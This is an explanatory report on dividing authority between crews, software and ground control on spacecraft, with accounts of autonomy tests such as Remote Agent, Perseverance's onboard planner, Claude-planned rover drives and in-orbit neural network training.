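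Ono and colleagues also suggest testing some abilities during the mission, shortly before the spacecraft needs them. A rover could try a new way of driving on safe ground, send the results to Earth and keep its old software in case the new version failed. They accept that this would not work for a flyby or other brief events that must go right the first time. The same applies to a landing or a descent through a vent in the ice toward a buried ocean. The spacecraft has the least time to consult Earth during such events, so this is when it most needs to adapt by itself, but it also has little chance to find out whether the adaptation works.

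## Design analysis: how crew, software and ground control can divide authority

Astronauts looking out of a window may notice an error in the software's model that the software cannot detect. They can correct it only if the designers gave them the authority to step in and enough time to do so. Engineers can decide the crew's authority on paper and roughly estimate the time available, but they need experiments to find out how well real crews perform.

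### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer comes from research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels, from a person who gets no help to a computer that ignores the person. Suppose two astronauts are 500 m above the Moon when they find boulders at their landing site, and several other sites are within reach. The ten levels, in the wording that later became standard, would divide the choice of a new site like this:

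| Level | How the lander gets a new site |
|---|---|
| 1 | The crew find a site without help. |
| 2 | The computer displays every site within reach. |
| 3 | The computer displays a few of the best sites. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one site. |
| 5 | The computer recommends a site and flies there if the crew approve. |
| 6 | The computer flies to its chosen site unless the crew veto it within a set time. |
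| 7 | The computer changes course, then informs the crew. |
| 8 | The computer changes course and informs the crew only if they ask. |
| 9 | The computer changes course and informs the crew only if its program calls for it. |
| 10 | The computer changes course and takes no account of the crew. |

If the crew do nothing, the lander continues toward the boulders at level 5 but diverts at level 6. Level 6 is safer when the crew are likely to be busy, unless the software has mistaken shadows for boulders and diverts from a good site to a worse one.

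A single level of automation can describe the choice of site but not the whole landing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On this descent, a laser scanner might measure the ground and software might turn the measurements into a map of slopes and rocks, with almost no human involvement. The crew might then pick one of three recommended sites, which is level 3. The computer would control the engine and tilt the lander to get there, and even the Apollo astronauts steered their landers through a computer.

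The four functions depend on one another, however. If the software maps a dust-filled crater as firm, level ground, the crew may choose it from the list. They have the authority to decide, but the error occurred before the decision reached them. To catch the error, they need information that hasn't passed through the same analysis, such as a view from a window or a reading from a second instrument.

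Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose each level mainly by its effects on people: how much work they have, how well they follow events, whether they come to trust the machine too much, and whether they lose skill. They treated the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes as secondary. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are therefore more useful for specifying a design than for predicting how a crew will perform with it.

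### When the crew command and the software assists

One option is to leave the decisions with the crew and have the software calculate, display and advise. People who are steering already know what the vehicle has been doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) explains that operators who control a process by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up of the predictions and decisions they have drawn from the readings rather than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so some operators come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. A pilot who has flown the whole descent already has such a picture when something odd happens. Pilots can also react to a condition that nobody listed in advance, because they can see that the ground looks wrong without a prepared response.

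The main weakness of this arrangement is that people are slow and a crew is small. Two astronauts would have to follow fuel, altitude, speed and terrain at once, and a fault would add to the load just when they had the least attention to spare. Advice from a computer does not always help. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people performed worse with computer assistance because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thinks only a reliable automatic response will work, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

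### When the software flies and the crew can veto

Alternatively, the software can fly while the crew watch, ready to abort or take over. Software can make hundreds of small corrections a minute without tiring, and the crew need only recognise that something is wrong. Pressing an abort button takes much less skill than landing by hand, so a crew can more easily stay in practice over a long voyage.

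Bainbridge made the best-known argument against relying on people in this way. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the ones they could not automate, so the operator gets the hardest tasks with the least practice. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly and how quickly to respond, so an experienced pilot who has only monitored for months may overcorrect like a beginner. The pilot is also likely to have to take over when something has already gone wrong with the vehicle and flying it takes more skill than usual.

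Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a thruster gradually weakens, the autopilot may keep the lander steady by firing it for longer, until the thruster reaches its limit. The crew would then take over a vehicle that had seemed healthy a moment earlier. Researchers call this combination of lost awareness and lost skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

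Bainbridge also argues that if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This is a serious objection to having people check a computer's arithmetic, but a weaker one when the likely mistake concerns the outside world. An astronaut who sees a boulder field below can tell that the computer has chosen a bad site without repeating its calculations.

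A veto can also do harm, because people sometimes use it when nothing is wrong. Suppose the software alone would crash in 10 of every 1,000 landings, and the crew catch 8 of those 10 errors but also take over needlessly in 2% of the landings that would have gone well. If 5% of manual landings end in a crash, the crew's interventions reduce losses from 10 to about 3.4 per 1,000 landings. But if the software improves until it would crash only once in 1,000 landings, the same crew raise losses from 1 to about 1.2, because they have fewer errors to catch and about as many chances to intervene by mistake.

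These figures are invented, and a safer kind of intervention would change the result. If the crew abort to orbit instead and only 1% of aborts are fatal, about 0.4 crews are lost per 1,000 landings with the better software and a veto, and the veto is still worthwhile. However, crews would needlessly abandon about 20 landings. The calculation also requires the software's failure rate, which nobody knows for ground that the designers have not modelled. A crew's veto is therefore easiest to defend on early landings at unfamiliar sites.

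### When authority shifts during the flight

Neither people nor software are best at every stage of a flight, so designers can let authority move between them. The crew might choose the landing site while there is plenty of time, and the software might take the last few metres, when dust hides the ground. If a fault overloaded the crew, the software could take over routine steering while they investigated. In quiet periods it could return tasks to the crew to keep them in practice. Bainbridge suggests that process operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible.

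Transferring control during a mission matches how the available time *T* changes, but every transfer adds a chance of confusion. The crew may think the computer is braking while it is waiting for their input. The control settings can also differ at the moment of transfer. If the autopilot has the engine at 60% thrust and the pilot's throttle is at 40%, the thrust will drop suddenly when the pilot takes over unless the software blends the two settings.

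Automatic transfers also require the software to detect when the crew are overloaded, which is hard because an astronaut who stops touching the controls may be unconscious or may be thinking hard. Software that misreads a sensor could also take control because of an emergency that doesn't exist. Testing becomes more difficult as well. If either the crew or the software can control each of eight functions, engineers have to test 256 possible arrangements and the transfers between them.

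A fixed schedule avoids much of this. The crew might have the final choice of site down to 100 m, after which the software would land unless they aborted. Everyone would know the arrangement in advance and could practise it. The schedule would work poorly if a fault upset it, so the crew would still need a way to take control early. For a landing, a fixed schedule is probably a better compromise than letting software judge the crew's state of mind.

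### The takeover budget

Whichever arrangement the designers choose, a person's authority to intervene is worth little without time to use it. Suppose a lander's guidance fails 20 seconds before the point of no return, after which neither steering nor an abort can prevent a crash. The crew need time to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and respond, and the response includes the time the vehicle takes to react. With illustrative figures, the margin is

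20 − (4 + 7 + 3 + 4) = 2 seconds.

A pilot who was already steering might understand the problem in 2 seconds instead of 7, which would raise the margin to 7 seconds. If the autopilot hid the fault by compensating for it, detection might take 10 seconds instead of 4, and the crew would respond 4 seconds too late. With a 5-second round trip for the signal, controllers on Earth working at the crew's original speed would miss the deadline by 3 seconds.

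Average times understate the risk of a takeover. Suppose the four times vary independently, with standard deviations of 2, 4, 2 and 1 seconds. The total then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 16 + 4 + 1) = 5 seconds. If it follows a normal distribution, the crew will finish within 20 seconds only about 66% of the time. They would need about 30 seconds to finish 99% of the time. Real delays are probably worse, because someone who is slow to understand a fault will often also be slow to decide, and a few people will settle on the wrong explanation.

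An alarm may widen the margin by shortening detection, and practice may do so by shortening the response. Designers can save the most time by removing the crew's need to understand the fault. If the crew have trained to abort whenever two altimeters disagree by a set amount, they might detect the disagreement in 4 seconds, decide in 1 and respond in 3, which leaves a margin of 12 seconds. Bainbridge describes using such heavily practised responses to gain time, but points out that they work only if the training covers every kind of failure. Instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general strategies for those.

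Engineers can also delay the point of no return by designing a lander that can hover, which gives the crew more time but uses more fuel. Ten seconds of hovering above the Moon uses enough fuel to change the lander's speed by about 16 metres per second, a little under 1% of the speed change that a landing from low orbit requires. The extra time is worth that fuel if the lander hovers before the failure or the crew can still control the engine, but hovering doesn't help a crew who cannot stop the descent.

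All the step times here are guesses, though simulator studies have measured takeover times. But the structure of the calculation shows which designs to doubt. If a safety case depends on a person taking over within a few seconds of an unexpected failure, an abort button in the cockpit does not make it convincing.

### What NASA's human-rating rules require

NASA's rules for certifying crewed spacecraft require the crew to have several powers, with exceptions that reflect these limits on time. Version C of the governing document, NPR 8705.2, took effect in July 2017, and a 2024 directives list gave its expiry date as July 2024. In December 2023, NASA moved the technical rules unchanged to a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023). *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out closely matching rules for spacecraft beyond low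 Earth orbit, except the Orion capsule and its rocket and ground systems.

The crew must be able to manually control the spacecraft's flight path and the direction it points. The 2023 standard exempts the part of a launch inside the atmosphere, where the vehicle has so little structural and thermal margin that a pilot could only follow the computer's path. NASA explains that the rule also does not apply when nothing can steer the craft, such as when it hangs under parachutes. Separate rules require the vehicle to handle well and to have the displays or windows the crew need to fly it.

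According to the explanation attached to the manual-control rule, a lander's crew must be able to command any path that the flight control system can fly. A lander does not comply if its crew can only choose among options that the automatic guidance offers, so levels 2 to 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale would not be enough by themselves. This rule is at issue in the dispute over manual control of SpaceX's Starship lander.

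At minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance software and send commands directly to the flight control system. NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust arrangement. With the minimum arrangement, the pilot's commands still pass through the flight control software, so a failure in that software could disable both the autopilot and the manual controls.

Another rule requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or change of mode, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. This exception fits the takeover budget, since a design that handed over control with one second left could kill the crew. It also gives designers considerable room to argue that an override is unsafe during the part of the descent when the crew would most want it. That argument would depend on estimates of how quickly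 people respond.

For launches, the rules require software to start an abort when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because people would be too slow. The crew and ground control must also be able to start one, since they will probably have information that the software lacks. To limit the harm from human error, the rules also require the spacecraft to survive at least one accidental action by an operator, including a controller on Earth, even if a part has already failed.

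NASA's rule on autonomous operation makes vital functions independent of Earth. For landings, NASA similarly requires that the crew be able to abort a lunar descent and return safely without help from the ground. Each programme decides how much of the descent the abort must cover, with a goal of 100%.

Bayt's rules deal more directly with software that fails on every computer at once. Backup computers that run the same software can all stop under the same unexpected condition, and restarting them may take longer than the crew can survive. A programme can provide a different kind of backup, plan a recovery if there is time for one, or justify accepting the risk. Bayt calls the parts of a flight with no time to recover "blackout zones". A NASA associate administrator must endorse any request to waive a control rule, and four other senior officials must agree.

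These rules guarantee a crew certain controls but not a minimum amount of time to use them. A lander could meet the manual-control rule and still leave its crew too little time to save it. Engineers have to show separately that the controls would help in the failures they expect, and this is hard to show for unexpected failures.

### Ships with nobody aboard

Crewed spacecraft may spend much of their lives empty, with nobody aboard to use a veto. NASA planned Gateway as a small station near the Moon that would house four people for only a few months each year. According to Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, it had to be able to run for up to 21 days without a crew or any communication with the ground. The short communication delay near the Moon did not require this, but the designers wanted to rehearse for Mars, and an early plan limited communications with the empty station to eight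 hours a week.

Frank describes a test of a vehicle system manager, a program that monitors the whole ship, finds faults and revises the schedule. In a partly simulated habitat, it ran the power supply, life support and other equipment through a 55-minute eclipse, when the solar panels produced no power. It tracked 208 measurements, could respond to 159 faults, and made a new plan every five minutes or whenever a fault occurred. The engineers tried eight scenarios, which showed that the parts could work together. But 21 days is about 550 times as long as the eclipse, and the test used faults that the engineers had already modelled, so it provides little evidence about slow deterioration or a fault that isn't among the 159.

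A ship at Mars would need this independence because it would sometimes have neither a crew aboard nor contact with Earth. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee et al., 2018) examines a ship that waits in orbit while its crew work on the surface. It assumes a stay at Mars of about 500 days, with the two to three weeks of conjunction blackout falling while the ship is empty. The ship would also lose contact with Earth for about an hour of every two-hour orbit, when it passed behind Mars.

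Badger and colleagues judged each system by four intervals. Three are how often people normally send it commands, have to step in unexpectedly, and need its data. The fourth, which they call time to criticality, runs from the first sign of a problem until the problem seriously affects the ship if nobody responds. This is nearly the same as *T*. They required the time to criticality to be at least several hours for every system, so that the crew on the surface could help during the blackout.

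If the crew could contact the ship only once every six hours and needed two hours to work out a response, each fault would have to leave them at least eight hours to respond. Designers must slow down any fault that would act faster, or have software contain it, for example by closing a valve or switching to a spare heater, until people can diagnose it.

An empty ship is in some ways easier to run than an occupied one, because life support can do less and many faults become less urgent. But most other systems keep working, and no one is aboard to tend them. On the International Space Station, astronauts take samples, inspect equipment and deal with leaks and fires. Badger and colleagues consider replacing them with robots that carry sensors around the ship and operate valves. Engineers could instead put a motor on every valve, which might add weight and complexity, or let the returning crew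 make repairs in spacesuits. The last option is simple but risky, because those astronauts need the ship to get home.

When the crew is on Mars, software, controllers on Earth and the surface crew share authority over the ship. Badger and colleagues give the surface crew every command available to controllers on Earth, but think the crew should use them mainly in emergencies. That is sensible, since people exploring Mars have little time to manage a second spacecraft. But controllers might send a command based on data 20 minutes old just as the surface crew responds to something newer. The designers need a rule for these conflicts. For example, the ship could reject any command from Earth that assumes an out-of-date state.

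### Crews who are asleep or incapacitated

NASA's rules cover times when a crew is unavailable. People elsewhere must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft when the mission requires it or when doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. NASA expects mission control to do this in many cases but does not require constant communication. Near the Moon, controllers can watch over a sleeping crew. Near Mars, they can advise on slow problems, but software has to handle fast ones until a crew member wakes up.

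Sleep adds to the time a crew needs to take over, because an astronaut may need several minutes to wake, reach a display and think clearly. Bayt's rules require alarms for faults in critical systems to reach the crew wherever they are. A crew of four could also keep someone awake at all times with six-hour watches, but by Bainbridge's half-hour figure, the person on watch would need to do more than stare at a screen. Software would still need authority over anything that became dangerous within a few minutes.

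An autonomous spacecraft can be independent of Earth but still depend on its crew. If an astronaut has to close a valve by hand, for example, smoke or illness that disables the whole crew could lead to their deaths. Software therefore needs to be able to perform urgent functions without the crew or the ground. Designers must also decide when it should take over from people who are still aboard. It could sound an alarm, wait as long as the fault allows, and then take the mildest protective action that the crew could later reverse.

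Authority is harder to assign when the crew are conscious but impaired. Low oxygen can damage judgement before a person notices anything wrong, so an astronaut might confidently cancel the response that would save everyone. The override rule lets the astronaut take manual control unless the switch itself would be catastrophic. Designers could require a second crew member to confirm an irreversible command, but low oxygen would probably affect both of them. They could also let the software refuse the command, but if its oxygen sensor gave a false low reading, it would stop a healthy crew from controlling their ship.

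## Tests in flight of software that makes its own decisions

In May 1999, NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology, to a program called Remote Agent. Controllers sent Remote Agent goals instead of timed commands. These goals included running the ion engine for a certain period and photographing asteroids to check the probe's position. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of artificial intelligence aboard spacecraft with this experiment.

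Remote Agent had three parts. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule that stayed within limits on time and power. Its executive broke each scheduled activity into detailed commands, issued them and checked the results. A diagnosis program used a model of the components to locate faults, as in the earlier example of the wheel and the gyroscope. If a component had failed, this program searched for another way to do its job. If there was none, the executive requested a new schedule from the planner.

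The experiment began on 17 May. The next morning, controllers noticed that the ion engine was still running after Remote Agent should have switched it off. The executive, which ran several processes at once, had jammed. One process had checked whether an event had happened, found that it hadn't, and started to wait for a signal. But another process had sent the signal between the check and the wait, so the first process missed it and waited indefinitely, and the second ended up waiting for the first. The code had run thousands of times on the ground without this happening. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found an error of the same kind by mathematically checking a different part of the executive, but nobody had checked this part.

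Controllers stopped the program and ran a shorter, six-hour test on 21 May that covered the remaining objectives. Engineers also simulated several faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a thruster stuck shut. Remote Agent made a new schedule to deal with the camera and changed how the probe used its other thrusters. The experiment showed that such software could control a real spacecraft. It is weaker evidence about conditions the software has no model of, because the engineers chose faults that the diagnosis program's model could represent. People on Earth had to deal with the one unexpected problem, which arose in the software itself.

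### Why Mars rovers had time to spare

Remote Agent controlled its spacecraft for little more than a day, whereas a planner on NASA's Perseverance rover has managed the rover's daily schedule since 5 October 2023. Engineers built the planner because Mars rovers kept finishing their work early.

As Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust*, teams had run every earlier Mars rover from a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times for waking, heating, working and sleeping. They had to predict how long each activity would take. If they guessed too low, one activity could run into the next or drain the battery, so they guessed high and added a margin. A study of the Curiosity rover found that activities used, on average, 28% less of the rover's resources than predicted. At that rate, a drive with a 100-minute slot would take 72 minutes, and the rover would sit idle for the other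 28.

The idle time also uses energy. Chien (2025) points out in *Trusted AI on Mars* that Perseverance loses charge just by being awake, so it naps during the day. A planner can correct the forecasts during the day by measuring how long an activity took or how warm a motor is.

### How the planner builds a schedule

People on Earth still decide what Perseverance should do. They send up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a range of allowed start times, and conditions such as having finished a drive. The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority, puts each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never moves one it has already placed. Computer scientists would call this a greedy search without backtracking.

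This method can miss good schedules. Suppose a panorama has the highest priority, takes an hour and can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00. A frost measurement has the next priority, also takes an hour, and has to start at 10:00. If the scheduler puts the panorama at 10:00, it can't fit in the frost measurement. A scheduler that backtracked could move the panorama to 11:00 and fit in both. But 20 activities can go in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and the scheduler shares a slow processor with the rest of the flight software. According to Chien's slides, operators on Earth consider the search order on days when it matters.

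The engineers also limited how many activities the scheduler considers at once. Their formula for its running time includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number could make that part of the calculation take eight times as long. They replaced an open-ended search for the right time to start heating with a lookup table, which helped them prove that the scheduler would always finish.

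Scheduling takes time, so an activity due to start immediately might already be late when the new schedule is ready. The scheduler therefore doesn't add new activities to a short window at the start of the schedule. A second program, the plan controller, handles the activities already committed. It can start one early if the rover is idle, or delay one if a motor is still cold. If the delay becomes too long, the activity loses its slot and the scheduler looks for another. The engineers had worked out how to vary the window's length by predicting how long each scheduling run would take, but decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra testing.

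The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or loses its slot, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers a revision about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), a later talk with the same title, gives an average of 16 revisions a day. Some of those are routine, so surprises must cause fewer than 16.

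The conditions that link activities determine how far a failure spreads. A strict condition lets an activity start only if an earlier one succeeded. A looser condition lets it start once the earlier activity has finished or dropped out of the schedule. In one test, engineers forced the first activity in a plan to fail. An activity that depended on its success dropped out, as they intended, but the next two still ran because they had the looser condition. If every activity had used the strict condition, a single failure could have cancelled the rest of the day's activities.

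### Heating and energy

The rover's motors and instruments have to be warm before it can use them safely. Warming them takes more time and energy in the cold morning. Two activities that use the same heated part can share a warm-up if they are scheduled close together. The energy an activity needs therefore depends on when it happens and which other activities are scheduled near it. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner treats the temperature as constant within each ten-minute interval.

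Under the old system, teams combined cautious temperature forecasts with cautious heating times. Heating often finished early, and the rover then used more energy to keep the equipment warm until the fixed start time, so SHERLOC, an instrument that searches for organic material with an ultraviolet laser, often worked at temperatures above its ideal range. The planner can check the actual temperature, start heating later, and begin the observation as soon as the instrument is ready. Chien argues that this improves the measurements as well as saving energy.

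The planner needs some freedom to move start times to make these savings. If a heated activity can move by less than 15 minutes, a program on Earth adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes sooner and keeps its heaters on for longer. Operators who fix a start time out of habit can therefore lose some of the savings.

The rover can't always use the energy it saves. Parjan and Gaines report that in the first months, about 20% of the savings went to waste because the battery had reached its charge limit. A second version of the software let operators add optional activities for the rover to carry out the same day if it had enough energy.

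### From test bench to Mars

Development began in 2016. The engineers did most of the testing for the first version in 2022, when Perseverance had been working on Mars for over a year. They could therefore adapt real plans from the mission instead of inventing all their test cases. They checked 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, mostly on a simulator that ran six times faster than real time.

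The tests exposed 57 anomalies, and several of the most serious involved heating. The engineers corrected some of them in the software. For others, they wrote rules for operators to follow when preparing plans. Such rules are reasonable for a rover that gets new plans every day or two, but would give much less protection to a distant probe that had to make its own plans for months.

In July and November 2022, the team rehearsed on a nearly identical rover on Earth. Between May and July 2023, they ran three short trials on Mars to demonstrate basic functions, and in August they held a final readiness test with the rover on Earth. More than 150 staff completed a seven-session course of over ten hours before the planner took over in October.

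A month later, the mission returned to its old fixed schedule from 8 November to 1 December, while Mars passed behind the Sun. A fixed schedule may have been adequate for a parked rover with little to do, but it left the planner unused during the weeks when people were least able to help. By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, or Martian days, so people were sending a new plan every 1.7 sols on average.

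By December 2025, the planner had worked for more than 700 sols, and under its control the rover had driven over 20 km and carried out more than 12,000 activities. Chien reported in 2025 that an anomaly had never forced the mission to return to the old system. If sols are independent and similar, 656 of them without such a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 220 sols. This is good evidence for routine work on Mars, but it doesn't apply to a lander or to a world where conditions differ greatly from those the planner has operated in.

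### How much the planner increased science

The planner sometimes had obvious benefits. On the way to its parking place for the 2023 conjunction, Perseverance drove 70 m further than predicted, which freed a sol for other work. The rover also collected a rock core called Sapphire Canyon, which contains possible signs of ancient life, during a three-sol plan under the planner's control, although a rover with a fixed schedule could have drilled the same rock, perhaps a few days later.

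Optional activities provide a rough measure of the gain. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities that operators had requested directly. The net gain could be smaller, because operators might have included some of the optional activities in an ordinary plan if they had not been able to mark them as optional. The high completion rate also suggests that operators were still asking for too little. If they offered more optional activities, the rover might complete a smaller share but do more science overall.

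Chien thinks the planner contributes more by shortening work that takes many sols. A rover that finishes each day with more charge needs fewer rest days to recharge, so it reaches the next important measurement sooner. Counting optional activities would not capture this benefit.

In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported that the planner had increased Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The next day, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) described a significant fall in idle time in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Idle time can be measured directly, but a gain in productivity depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done without the planner.

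No way of estimating the planner's effect is ideal. Comparing the years before and after October 2023 would mix that effect with other changes, since the rover climbed out of Jezero Crater onto different ground and its operators gained experience. Simulation can remove those differences. Before the rollout, for example, engineers replayed plans from sols 385 to 410 with the planner in control to see how far the rover would have driven. But the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents the rover and Mars.

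The mission could have run a controlled trial by choosing the old or new system at random for each plan. If the scientific output of a plan typically varied by 50% of the average, the team would have needed about 390 plans with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At 1.7 sols per plan, the trial would have taken nearly four years, and the rover would have spent half of that time using the system the team expected to be worse.

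The planner has run the rover for hundreds of sols, which is strong evidence that it can do the job and that the rover could respond to changes a fixed schedule would have ignored. Without a control group, however, the data are not enough to distinguish a 5% gain in science from a 15% gain. The extra activities and shorter campaigns make the 10% figure plausible, but it is less certain than the planner's record of reliable operation.

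### Choosing what to measure

The planner schedules activities that people have requested. AEGIS, another autonomous system that Chien lists for Perseverance, can choose a scientific target. NASA first put it into routine use on Curiosity in 2016. AEGIS finds rocks in pictures from the navigation cameras, ranks them by criteria set by scientists, and points an instrument at the best one. The rover can therefore take a measurement straight after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new location.

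AEGIS is easier to evaluate than the planner, because scientists can look at the same picture later and judge its choice. Over 2.5 km of unexplored ground, Curiosity's version picked the most desired type of material more than 93% of the time. Its developers estimated that aiming without it would have succeeded about 24% of the time. Scientists had set its selection criteria, so it could apply their preferences to rocks they had never seen, but it might pass over something more interesting that didn't fit.

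### Two drives planned with Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m along routes that Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, had planned on Earth. Human drivers usually plan the rover's routes as a series of waypoints no more than about 100 m apart. The rover drives from one to the next, using its own navigation software to avoid obstacles.

JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed high-resolution orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers also gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its draft,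 and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The two accounts differ slightly on what data Claude had. JPL states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude did not have the ground-level pictures from the rover's cameras. The pictures gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes the changes as minor. It has an obvious interest in presenting the drives as a success, which makes its admission about the missing pictures more credible.

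The engineers also ran the commands through the rover simulation they use for ordinary drives. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position, look for hazards and check that the commands would work with the flight software. The simulation is good at catching an invalid command or a path across a known slope, but it depends on its terrain data. The drivers improved the route through the corridor because they had a second source of information about the ground.

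Planning a route on Earth is much easier than making decisions aboard a spacecraft. The engineers could correct or reject Claude's route before sending it to Mars. An onboard system would have to act without that review and run on the spacecraft's own computer. In the rule *T* < 2*d* + *h* + *w*, Claude can reduce *h*, the time people need to choose a response, but not the signal delay *d* or the wait *w* for the next contact. The engineers estimate that it could halve the time they spend planning routes.

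Two drives are also too few to estimate reliability. A method that failed on half its drives would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. In a better test, Claude and human drivers would separately plan routes for the same drives, and other drivers would compare the routes without knowing who had planned each one. This test could use hundreds of past drives without putting the rover at risk.

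### Training a network in orbit

Lupu and colleagues trained a neural network aboard a small satellite, about 500 km above Earth, and used the network to point the satellite at the Moon. The satellite carried a heat-sensing camera and a small commercial graphics processor. The network had to mark the part of each image that showed the Moon, and glare and streaks made this harder.

The team had already given the network general training on the ground. The satellite then collected images in orbit and sent them to Earth, where the team labelled 40 of them and sent the labels back. The labels took up only 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a new version of the network. In August 2025, the satellite's computer trained the network by going through the training images 60 times in about 13 minutes. The network's outlines of the Moon then scored above 0.9 for overlap with the correct outlines,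 where 1 is perfect. However, the team kept only eight of the 40 images for testing, which is too few to show how well the network would handle unfamiliar views.

Using the network to steer the satellite was harder. The code crashed on the first of seven attempts, in November 2025. On the second, the software that estimated the Moon's position lost track of it. The satellite kept overshooting on several later attempts. Only the last two attempts, in late January 2026, produced stable tracking. Their average errors over the first three minutes were about 7 and 14 pixels, compared with 168 to 580 pixels in the previous four runs.

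A simple mistake caused part of the trouble. The software multiplied the Moon's distance from the centre of the image by a number called the gain, then turned the satellite by the result. If the distance is *e* and the gain is *g*, a perfect turn leaves a new distance of

(1 − *g*)*e*.

The team had accidentally set *g* to 2. If the Moon was 10 pixels to the left, the satellite would turn by 20 pixels, leave the Moon 10 pixels to the right, and then repeat the error in the other direction. With *g* = ½, the distance would fall from 10 pixels to 5, then to 2.5. Delay made the problem worse. The camera took one image a second and held four in its buffer, so the software could be steering by an image several seconds old. The team shortened the buffer and doubled the rate to two images a second.

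The network could recognise the Moon, but no software aboard could diagnose why the satellite kept missing it. People found the causes by studying the data between runs and then changed the settings. The trial is therefore evidence that a spacecraft can update its perception in orbit, but not that it can correct its own control system.

A ground test had earlier revealed a different mistake. The engineers had checked the power supply by making the processor multiply matrices continuously, which used more power on average than training but did not produce the short, high spikes in current that training did. On a ground copy, these spikes cut off power to the computer after about 30 seconds. The engineers solved the problem by reducing the processor's power setting from 20 watts to 15.

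Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that depending on labels from Earth will be a serious limitation for exploration. People can label the Moon because they know what it looks like. If a probe found unfamiliar terrain, they might be unable to label it until after visiting, and the signal delay would slow every round of training. The satellite also had safeguards that made experiments less dangerous. Its main computer could switch off the experimental equipment, and its antennas could reach Earth from almost any orientation, so a pointing error was unlikely to cut off contact.

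### A planned mission without ground commands

The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans for its Autonomy-1 spacecraft to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after separating from its rocket, Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

If AstroForge keeps to that rule, nobody could correct a setting or send a better plan halfway through, which would avoid an ambiguity in the earlier trials. But a spacecraft following a fixed script could also finish without commands if nothing unexpected happened. To judge the result, engineers would need a record of the choices the software made and of any conditions its designers hadn't foreseen. The company would also have to decide beforehand whether to let the spacecraft fail if one command could save it.

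## The record of missions at surfaces nobody had mapped

Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx reached asteroids too rough to touch down on safely as planned. China's Tianwen-2 had to sample a tiny, spinning asteroid that no spacecraft had visited. The Perseverance rover had good orbital maps of Mars, but they didn't show how well its wheels would grip the soil.

### Ryugu: a landing site smaller than the landing error

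Hayabusa2 arrived at the asteroid Ryugu in June 2018. An earlier Japanese probe, Hayabusa, had dropped a marker near the end of its descent and tracked it to control its sideways speed. Nobody could predict exactly where a falling marker would end up, so this method needed a fairly flat area about 100 m wide (*The science from asteroid sample return missions*, 2026). The Japanese space agency, JAXA (2018), required that width for any landing site on Ryugu. It also ruled out average slopes above 30 degrees, because of the way the solar panels had to face, and anywhere more than about 200 m north or south of the equator.

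Boulders covered Ryugu, and the Hayabusa2 mission found no flat ground even 30 m across, according to JAXA's *The touchdown site*. The team postponed the landing scheduled for late October 2018 and used a descent that month only to drop a marker near the intended site. Engineers then examined the marker's surroundings in detail and chose a landing circle 3 m in radius. In February 2019, the spacecraft descended again and steered to a position measured from the marker.

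Suppose a marker can land anywhere within 50 m of its aiming point. If the spacecraft follows the marker down, every spot within those 50 m has to be safe. If the marker is already on the ground, engineers can measure its position and tell the spacecraft to land, say, 5 m north-west of it. The only remaining error is in steering, which was about 1 m on Ryugu.

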